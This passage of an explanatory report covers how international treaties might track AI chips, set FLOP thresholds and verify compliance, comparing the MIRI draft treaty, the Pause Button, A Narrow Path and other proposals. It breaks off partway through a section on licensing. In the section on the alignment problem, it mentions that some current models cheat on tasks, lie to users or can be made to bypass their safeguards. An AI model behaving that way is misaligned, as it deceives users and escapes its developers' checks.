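# Compute Tracking and Hardware Controls in International Treaties on AI Development

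## What a treaty on AI development would have to count and check

A treaty on AI development would be an agreement between states to halt, cap or license the training of the most capable AI systems. Research and advocacy groups have published several drafts, but no state has signed one. As of December 2026, the official talks between the United States and China cover incident warnings and testing practice, but not limits on AI development. The drafts differ on how much AI development should continue, but nearly all depend on the same technical tools. The parties would count and locate the specialised chips that AI systems run on, limit what those chips can do, and check what their owners have used them for.

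### Training, post-training and inference

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. Training is the computation that sets the weights. The developer runs enormous quantities of text, images or code through the model, and a program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Post-training is the later part of training, in which the developer refines an existing model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions.

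Most chips that run AI can also train it, according to the *Summary* of verification research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants frontier training halted. This makes a treaty difficult to check, because the hardware alone does not prove an operator's claim that a data centre only serves customers, even if the claim is true. Both uses are substantial. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its computing capacity roughly evenly between inference and research in 2025.

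Drafters focus on computing work, or compute, because it tracks capability reasonably well. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. By Epoch AI's figures, the compute used to train frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The relation is loose, however, and OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier and weaker GPT-4.5. Epoch AI adds that the total for GPT-5 was probably higher once the experiments before the final run are included. A treaty would have to cover such experiments too. Published figures for "training compute" normally include only the final run, but most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, which a limit on final runs alone would not restrict.

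### From FLOP to chips

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. Treaty thresholds use both measures. Limits on total FLOP restrict the size of the training runs a developer may carry out, and limits on FLOP per second restrict how much computing hardware an owner may hold without supervision.

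Suppose a chip performs 10^15 FLOP per second, which is about what Nvidia's H100 manages at the numerical precision common in training. No cluster sustains its peak speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, so assume 40% utilisation. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, and the chip therefore completes 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP, each day. The length of any run follows:

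days = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 3.5 × 10^19)

| Size of run | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2,500 years | 40 years | 145 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 5,000 years | 79 years | 290 days |

One published draft would begin monitoring at sixteen chips, which fill two ordinary AI servers. Most proposed limits fall between 10^22 and 10^27 FLOP, so the choice of threshold determines whether inspectors are looking for equipment that fits in a cupboard or for an industrial site.

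The run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the table trained Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It is the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a public estimate. The estimate is uncertain because it relies largely on statements from xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. If the fivefold annual growth has continued since Grok 4's release, the largest runs of late 2026 are well past 10^27 FLOP.

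Some of the durations in the table are too long to be practical. A developer who starts a five-year run today will probably be overtaken by one who starts in three years with better chips and methods. For this reason, Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are unlikely to be worthwhile. Under that limit, 100,000 chips is near the minimum for a run of 10^27 FLOP, though Epoch's Josh You puts the figure at 200,000 or more in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But the nine-month limit assumes that hardware and methods keep improving at their recent pace. Under a treaty that slowed both, a violator would lose less by running a small cluster for a long time, so the drafters cannot simply dismiss the slow entries in the table.

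AI chips vary in computing power, so analysts convert them to a common unit. To express a chip in H100-equivalents, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* follows Epoch AI's method and divides the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's ("8-bit" describes how coarsely the chip stores each number). According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which produces Google's own AI chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal to about 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by about 65% over the previous quarter, while their combined computing power doubled. A registry that recorded only the number of chips would have understated the growth in computing power.

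The H100-equivalent leaves out memory and the speed at which chips communicate, both of which matter greatly for inference. Using an index that includes both, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Parties that wanted to limit the use of models as well as their training would need to add a second unit or replace the H100-equivalent with a better one.

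### Why chips rather than data or algorithms

Many properties of frontier AI models are hard to verify directly, even for their developers, according to *Verification of Frontier AI* by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists. It would therefore be hard to check compliance with a treaty that limits what AI systems can do, and the alternative is to limit the inputs used to make them. Chips are easier to track than datasets or algorithms, which anyone with access can copy and send abroad in minutes. A supplier can refuse to sell chips, an inspector can count them, and a large number in one place needs a building and a great deal of electricity. Ten thousand H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit. The UN board acknowledges that some countries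 already use export controls to keep chips from others, so any scheme for tracking chips would start with a history of suspicion.

Frontier training also needs many chips. A single H100 would take almost 40,000 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. Developers therefore divide the work among many thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results over fast connections, and the simplest way to do this is to put them in one large data centre. About 40% of the growth in training compute comes from using more chips per run, roughly 33% from longer runs and 27% from faster chips, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in *How AI Chips Are Made* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank.

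MIRI recommends that a treaty track chips rather than regulate large data centres. Many data centres do no AI training, and if a treaty monitored only the largest sites, cheats would have a reason to spread a training run across smaller ones. The treaty would then need to define which chips to track. Ordinary processors and most gaming cards are too weak to need monitoring at present, though MIRI expects that states would have to revise the threshold as algorithms improve.

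The strongest practical argument for counting chips is that so few companies can make them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic, the part of a chip that does the arithmetic. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that supply the logic with data quickly enough to keep it busy, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. TSMC then joins logic and memory in an advanced packaging process for which Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. Inspectors could check these firms' records against each other, because every finished chip uses a known quantity of memory and must pass through a packaging line.

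China has the most important alternative source of AI compute, but it is small for now. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, and its share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

This concentration helps with chips that have yet to be made, but much less with those already in use, which numbered about 20.2 million in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI. The ownership and location of existing compute are at least fairly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Use is more dispersed. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced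 frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a treaty that inspected only those developers would miss most of the hardware. Delay also makes the inventory harder, because the computing power that manufacturers add each quarter is doubling about every nine months, and someone must later find each chip sold before an agreement takes effect or persuade its owner to declare it.

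### Three parts of an agreement, three tasks for its mechanisms

Koopmanschap and Barten separate an international AI agreement into rules, an institution and technical mechanisms. The rules state what the parties commit to. The institution enforces them, settles disputes and penalises violations. The technical mechanisms, such as chip tracking and on-site inspection, produce the evidence the institution acts on and sometimes block a violation directly. Keeping these apart helps when reading the drafts, because people often mistake a flaw in one for a flaw in another. Even with perfect chip tracking, the parties would still have to decide where to set a threshold, and a well-chosen threshold is no use if nobody responds when a state exceeds it.

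Their paper deals with the mechanisms. It starts from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break the rules must be monitored, which leads to three tasks.

New AI chips would have to go to monitored facilities. Inspectors would track each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a declared data centre, and by default the parties would not allow transfers outside the regime. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, production there would stop.

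Most owners would declare their existing chips when the agreement took effect, and the parties would have to find the rest using satellite images, electricity records, sales documents and whistleblowers. If the tracking of new chips works, they need to complete this search only once, because hidden sites receive no more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten still judge the search the most likely of the three tasks to fail as thresholds fall, because a small site looks much like any other building.

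Finally, a treaty would have to keep monitored facilities from breaking the rules. Inspectors and cameras would watch the site, instruments would record power use and network traffic, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Functions built into the chips might automate part of this. If doubts remained, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

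Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight existing proposals and found that they focus mostly on monitored facilities. Seven call for on-site inspectors and seven for a chip registry, but only three call for inspections at chip factories.

The paper describes tracking new chips and monitoring declared facilities as technically achievable today, largely because each has a crude fallback, which is to halt chip production or cut a facility's power. That judgement deserves some caution because the state that hosts the factory or data centre must permit the fallback, and the paper leaves aside how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement. It also does not specify what response would follow detection or whether the prospect of that response would deter anyone.

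### The positions and what divides them

People who accept most of this groundwork still draw very different conclusions. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. It wants frontier training halted, and the corresponding draft treaty would put all large clusters under monitoring. Other drafts would let development continue under caps and licences. A more drastic approach would end production of chips that can train models, leaving less to monitor. Some researchers would develop ways to verify compliance before debating limits, because they think governments will not sign what they cannot check. Opponents of binding limits reject such treaties altogether.

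This disagreement is partly about values, but much of the rest comes from unsettled technical questions. A halt would be only as effective as the parties' ability to find hidden clusters. Licences depend on controls inside chips being able to withstand a determined state, and on operators being able to show what they computed without revealing commercial or military secrets. Any numerical threshold becomes less effective as better algorithms achieve the same results with less compute, and it is unclear how many years a given number would last. Arms control offers some experience with inspection between rivals, but how far it applies to chips is disputed, as is who would act against a major power caught cheating.

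## The case for halting frontier training and monitoring all large clusters

MIRI has worked out this position in the most detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The MIRI draft is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. Similar ideas appeared earlier in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

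### Why stop, and why everywhere

A frontier model's behaviour comes from training, which automatically adjusts hundreds of billions of weights, rather than from code written line by line. Researchers cannot tell from these weights why a model made a particular choice or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation, and they cannot set its goals by hand. Getting an AI system to reliably pursue what people intend is known as the alignment problem, and Scher and colleagues argue that developers have not solved even its easier versions. Users can still get current models to bypass their safeguards, and some models cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts. More capable models would pose harder problems, and people might be unable to recover from a failure.

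Some AI companies hope to have AI systems do the alignment research. The MIRI group replies that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, while systems that are good enough may already be misaligned. The group accepts that the plan might work but considers it an irresponsible gamble.

MIRI expects disaster, but the paper argues from a much lower risk. It cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperforms humans at every task. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, so a 10% risk of extinction should be enough to justify a halt. But these probabilities are opinions, and nobody can measure them. The argument will not persuade someone who puts the risk far lower, or who thinks a decades-long halt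 would be similarly dangerous.

One reason to stop early is that no one knows where the danger begins. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares continued development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. Stopping early is also more practical. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, a treaty has to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require much more intrusive inspection.

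On this view, a voluntary or national stop would not last because others would carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. Company leaders face the same problem. Several have spoken publicly of catastrophic risk while continuing to build, and Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would go ahead without him.

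### The limits on training and chips

Article I commits each party not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so in practice the obligations depend on a few numerical limits on training, and the treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds them without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

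| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, consent of US and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |
| Post-training with more than 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of models older than the treaty | Prohibited |
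| Keeping up to 16 H100-equivalents together | No monitoring |
| Keeping more than 16 together | Only in a monitored facility |

Article IV would normally cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that by mid-2025, and Grok 4's training run was about 500 times as large. The MIRI group set the limit below existing practice because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models from the same amount of compute. The group describes its numbers as best guesses that need further study.

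The lower limit on post-training is mainly for models that already exist. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could stop anyone from using a large cluster to improve them. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show the technical body its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

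Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross that threshold by accident. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster needs about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, so their times are shorter than those in the earlier table. Owners could try to evade the rule by splitting a large cluster into groups of sixteen. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, have fast connections between servers or work together on a task.

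Under Article V, the parties would have 120 days to find all larger clusters, register them and bring them into monitored facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Smaller clusters would move into shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The deadline conflicts with the paper's own timetable, which allows two years to register clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. Under that timetable, authorities are expected to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those above 100 by day 100.

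Article VI would require parties to track new chips, as outlined earlier, and halt untracked production. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty, which would give those countries a reason to join. The treaty's governing council could also cap annual production to prevent any state from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty.

Under Article VII, inspectors would monitor how the registered chips are used, and operators would have to switch off any whose use remained in doubt. The draft relies on inspectors at first because the MIRI group thinks on-chip controls will need another two to five years of development before they can withstand a state that owns the hardware.

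Article III gives daily administration to the technical body and final authority to an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The Council decides by consensus, so each member would have a veto. The veto reflects the fact that no AI treaty would work without both countries, but it weakens Article X, under which a party can ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval, but either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services, which are expected under the draft to keep monitoring anyway.

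### What continues and what stops

People could keep using the AI services that exist when the treaty takes effect, and companies could keep running them on monitored chips. Anyone could train small models without asking permission. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or self-driving cars, would continue, and the technical body could allow some of these projects to exceed 10^24 FLOP. Factories could keep making AI chips under supervision.

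No developer could train a successor to today's frontier models or substantially upgrade an existing one. Article VIII would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across many scattered clusters, and better AI chips and manufacturing processes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer losses.

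The draft leaves the use of existing models largely unrestricted because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Development has continued since then. If models in use when the treaty begins can do a substantial share of AI research, then by the draft's reasoning inspectors would need to control inference as well. The draft leaves open how difficult that would be.

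The treaty has no end date, but the Council would convene a review every three years. The restrictions might end once alignment researchers had several years of success and broadly agreed on their methods. Governments would also need controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project to develop AI further.

### Could states enforce a ban on research?

The research ban is the least familiar part of the draft, and the chip limits would not last long without it. The paper cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After n years, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take:

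10^24 ÷ 3^n

The compute required falls to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then do the work in about a week, and nobody would have to report it. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers, which may be impossible and which the MIRI group considers morally undesirable. Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute required by a factor of 7.2. An approach unlike today's might need very few chips from the start.

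The draft is vague about what it forbids. It restricts work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence and leaves the technical body to decide what this covers. Parties could not fund, teach or publish anything the body prohibited. But a method for training models on less data could help both a hospital with few patient records and a frontier developer, and its inventor may not know in advance how much it will advance AI capabilities.

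Enforcing the research ban would rely mostly on watching people. About 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, by the paper's estimate, and probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview them, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors reviewing the code of a permitted training run could also look for unfamiliar algorithms, which would suggest forbidden research. But many more people could violate the ban, since some 70,000 attend the top AI conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge. A handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be hard to find. Scher calls verification of the ban one of the plan's weak points.

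Scher and colleagues point out that states have restricted research before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. The United States used arms export rules to restrict private cryptography until 1996. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work so that they would not sell their expertise. These cases show that governments can impose such controls, but they are weak evidence that restrictions on AI research would succeed. AI methods are already public and in wide commercial use, and American courts have never settled whether the nuclear secrecy rule is compatible with free speech.

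The MIRI group agrees that restricting research is normally a bad idea but argues that this ban is necessary, because capabilities would keep rising through better algorithms if governments limited only chips. The group also argues that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban on funding and publication would slow the field even if some people broke it. This is persuasive up to a point. A long halt does need some limit on research, and an imperfect ban serves that purpose better than none. But every violation means the chip limits must be lowered sooner, and lower limits make hidden clusters harder to find.

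Critics may also worry about the power such surveillance would give governments. Supporters of a halt reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a fair argument against an unregulated race, but a weaker one against other forms of regulation, which might prevent the same concentration of power without monitoring researchers.

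### The use of force

Under the draft, a party accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, demand that the party give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII. These include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

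Any party could take such action on "credible evidence" that someone, including a country that had never joined, was working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules. The party would have to try sanctions and diplomacy first unless time was short, keep its response proportionate, state its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had ended. The other parties would agree not to treat the strike as aggression. The Council would review each case, but the draft does not require parties to get its permission first.

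This arrangement would leave the attacking state to judge the evidence. An intelligence service that mistook an ordinary data centre for a secret training site could start a war, and a later review would come too late to prevent it. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack. A country outside the treaty would not have agreed to tolerate a strike on its territory. Parties would also know that the registers they filed could be used to choose targets.

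According to Scher and colleagues, states already use force against weapons programmes they fear, regardless of treaties. They cite Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Writing the threat of force into the treaty would make it a clearer deterrent and allow the parties to set conditions on its use. Scher and colleagues do not expect diplomacy to stop every leader who might believe that superintelligence would benefit them.

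None of the states in these examples had nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built them and kept them despite sanctions, as the paper acknowledges. The threat of force is therefore credible against a small country with a hidden cluster, but much less so against the United States or China, whose compliance matters most. Article XV is meant to deter withdrawal by requiring a departing state to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. But a major power that had decided to race would have little reason to cooperate.

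The commentary on Article XV mentions some less violent options. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips, or the parties could place important clusters in third countries. The draft adopts neither, to keep its deterrent measures to a minimum.

### The Pause Button and Plan A

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would also stop training above a threshold but would rely more on hardware. Chips would contain tamper-proof limits on computation or need a licence to keep running. A global registry would track them from factory to owner, and export controls and production quotas would restrict supply. The paper does not set its own threshold. It gives two examples from regulatory proposals, 10^25 FLOP for a training run (ten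 times the MIRI limit) and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster (roughly 100,000 H100s).

Under the Pause Button proposal, an expert panel would lower the compute threshold whenever tests showed that a model had reached a given level of performance with less compute. The proposal does this instead of banning research. Governments would not have to police researchers, but smaller and smaller clusters would come under the rules. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, the Pause Button is one of two with no measures for detecting hidden facilities, although Koopmanschap helped to write it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also includes it among several international proposals that depend on technology not yet reliable enough for governments to use, such as meters inside chips that record how much computation the chips have done.

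The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, would slow development for about a decade. Its *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, recommends but does not predict a scenario called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's researchers think that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can gain time to prepare for it. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a secondhand summary, describes rapid growth in the early 2030s, then a pause for alignment research in the middle of the decade, when models reach the level of human geniuses. MIRI would stop development far before models reached that level.

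Plan A, written by Daniel Kokotajlo's team, has no central regulator. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes a system in which each country would supervise its own companies while the others checked. According to the summary, about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and monitoring would add an estimated 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new one.

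Its plan for a collapse of the deal is more developed than MIRI's. Each side could destroy the compute the other had added since the agreement, either with the kind of switches MIRI left out or by attacking data centres the other had built in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that neither would have to bomb the other's homeland to destroy its chips. This makes the threat more believable between nuclear powers. But both governments would have to put some of their most valuable infrastructure within a rival's reach, and Canada and Mongolia would have to accept the risk of an attack on their soil.

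*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains at length how each government would see the other's compute but gives no procedures for how the two would make decisions. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that the project's own assessment of verification lists core work, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started or behind schedule. MIRI's draft needs much of the same technology to let data centres keep operating. If the technology is not ready, the draft requires them to switch off, which protects the halt but would interrupt the AI services the draft is supposed to preserve.

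## The case for caps and licences that let development continue

The MIRI draft would prohibit training at a scale that dozens of existing models have already exceeded. Other drafters share much of MIRI's fear of superintelligence but would prohibit only the largest training runs and let supervised development continue below that scale.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to "close the gates" to AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people, but let companies keep building powerful tools. Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. His chapter *How to not build AGI* separates what states must prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from what they must manage. Rival states can enforce a prohibition only if its terms are precise enough to check, so he would express it in FLOP. Existing general-purpose models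 raise many borderline questions, which need institutions that can judge case by case.

A treaty of this kind sets two compute thresholds. The upper one is a hard cap that nobody may exceed. Between the two, a developer needs a licence and must show that it has taken precautions. Anything below the lower threshold stays under national law.

ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, finds a precedent in banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, states kept control of their own banking rules but agreed that banks whose failure would endanger the global system must meet shared standards, including holding extra capital. This is a reasonable precedent for the licence but a poorer one for the cap, because requiring extra capital makes a large bank safer without limiting its size.

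### Where the numbers come from

The two levels go back to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti helped to write in 2023. No party could develop, possess or use a model above its "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. Above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and advance predictions of dangerous capabilities. A single H100 can do 10^21 FLOP in about a month, so the lower threshold would have covered many university laboratories.

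Under the draft, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which are expected to fall as methods improve. A new international agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. States would also have to rehearse stopping a training run as it crossed the cap.

Miotti's later plan, *A Narrow Path*, written with colleagues for the campaign group ControlAI, keeps the two levels but raises the cap to 10^27 FLOP and the licence threshold to 10^25. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, while states set up a stable system of international oversight and scientists work out how to keep more powerful AI under human control.

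ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes three licences. Developers would need the first to train a model using more than 10^25 FLOP. Data centres and cloud providers would need the second to operate above 10^17 FLOP per second, which is about 100 H100s. Anyone building on a licensed model would need the third, but approval would be automatic unless they significantly increased the model's capabilities. ControlAI would also ban some things at any scale, including AI systems that improve other AI systems. Read literally, that ban would stop a developer from using one model to write code for the next.

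Aguirre proposes the same training thresholds as Miotti, but at the lower one, 10^25 FLOP, a developer would have to register the run rather than obtain a licence. A cluster of 10^18 FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote authority. Stricter requirements would depend on a model's capabilities and be heaviest for models that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers of those models would be liable for any harm, even if nobody could prove negligence. Aguirre set the cap at 10^27 FLOP because no developer had trained a system that large when he wrote in March 2025, and he accepts that better evidence might justify another number.

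He would also endorse *A Narrow Path*, which he describes as more centralised because it would channel all frontier development through one international body. He thinks this would take more political will than his own plan, which could start with the American government asking companies to stop any run above the cap while it negotiated with other countries.

Koopmanschap and Barten found that four of the eight proposals they compared name thresholds:

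| Proposal | Training cap (FLOP) | Training supervised above (FLOP) | Speed cap (FLOP per second) | Speed supervised above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24; post-training 10^23 | 10^22 | None | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Pause Button | 10^25, as an example | None | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 FLOP per second |

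The table counts only the Pause Button's training figure as a limit, as Koopmanschap and Barten do. The caps differ by a factor of 1,000. MIRI's cap would have prohibited Grok 4's training run, but the run would have been legal with a licence under *A Narrow Path* and with registration under Aguirre's plan.

These numbers mean little until the parties agree on what counts as a FLOP. The 2023 treaty defines it as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do most of their training at lower precision, so a literal reading would miss most of the computation the treaty was meant to limit. The definition also affects how much hardware a threshold allows. Aguirre equates his threshold of 10^18 FLOP per second with roughly 1,000 H100s running a model, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Much of that difference probably comes from the B200's ability to run models at lower precision.

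### What a speed limit adds

Together, a cap on total FLOP and a cap on speed set a minimum length for the largest legal run, which is the first cap divided by the second. In Aguirre's plan:

10^27 FLOP ÷ 10^20 FLOP per second = 10^7 seconds, or 116 days

*A Narrow Path* proposes capping training runs at 10^27 FLOP and clusters at 10^19 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the speed cap would take almost eight years to reach the training cap, while one ten times faster would take 290 days. Developers rarely find runs longer than about nine months worthwhile, and in that time a cluster at the speed cap completes only about 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of what the training cap allows. The speed cap would therefore restrict developers well before the training cap did. Slower runs also give inspectors longer to notice a prohibited run and stop it. Both effects depend on the speed cap applying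 to every chip working on a run, since a developer could otherwise divide the work between two sites.

A speed limit can also restrict finished models. Under a training cap alone, a company could legally train a model and then run thousands of copies together on one problem, or run a single copy far faster than any person thinks. Aguirre argues that preventing a runaway to superintelligence requires limits on both training and inference, and his speed cap mainly limits inference. He measures speed by dividing the computation behind each new output by the time since the last one. The measure includes every model that contributed, so a group of AI agents that share their results counts as one system.

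This would be hard to apply to a commercial service that answers thousands of unrelated questions on the same chips. Aguirre approximates it by using the speed of the whole cluster, but then a popular chatbot could reach the limit just by having many users.

### Limits that depend on test results

Any fixed compute limit involves a guess about where danger begins. A conditional treaty would let development continue until tests showed that it should stop. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals and outlines a treaty of this kind. It proposes a compute threshold without specifying its value, and sets no upper cap. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would choose the threshold and revise it. They would test every model above it during development, and if they found an unacceptable risk, the state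 responsible would have to pause the work. Unlike several other proposals, this one would not exempt a joint international laboratory from the limits.

A government that doubts AI is dangerous gives up little by joining such a treaty. If it is right, the tests will find no danger and its companies can keep developing AI.

The treaty relies on testers to judge whether a model is safe, which they cannot yet do. Rewording a test question can change a model's score significantly, and nobody can foresee every way a model might cause harm. Britain's institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a bad score is more informative than a good one. A model that fails a biology test probably cannot help someone make a bioweapon, but one that passes may still be unable to guide a novice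 through the work. Righetti would prefer tests that leave policymakers in little doubt, such as a randomised trial with non-experts.

Until such tests exist, the outcome will often depend on who bears the burden of proof. If regulators must prove danger, a training run continues whenever the results are inconclusive. Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil would make developers prove safety instead. Frontier developers would struggle to do that with current methods, so a conditional treaty with this rule could amount to a halt.

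The institutes would also judge their own countries' companies. Tests that require access to a model's weights may be possible only for the institute in the developer's home country, and other governments would have to accept its results. In that case, China would have to trust an American institute to stop an American company that was ahead. Aguirre also objects to building first and testing later, because a company that has spent heavily on a system will face enormous pressure to use it, and because someone may leak or steal it.

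The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) would define every level by risk. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and higher-risk AI would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could build very high-risk systems, and states would prohibit anything that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safeguards existed. These levels would not go out of date as a FLOP threshold does, but the parties would have more to argue about, because inspectors cannot count risk the way they count chips.

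### A licence for a run of 10^26 FLOP

The proposals cover different parts of the licensing process, and together they show roughly how it might work. For example, a company might want to train a general-purpose model with 10^26 FLOP, which would take about 290 days on 10,000 H100s. The run would exceed the licence thresholds in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan but stay within their caps.

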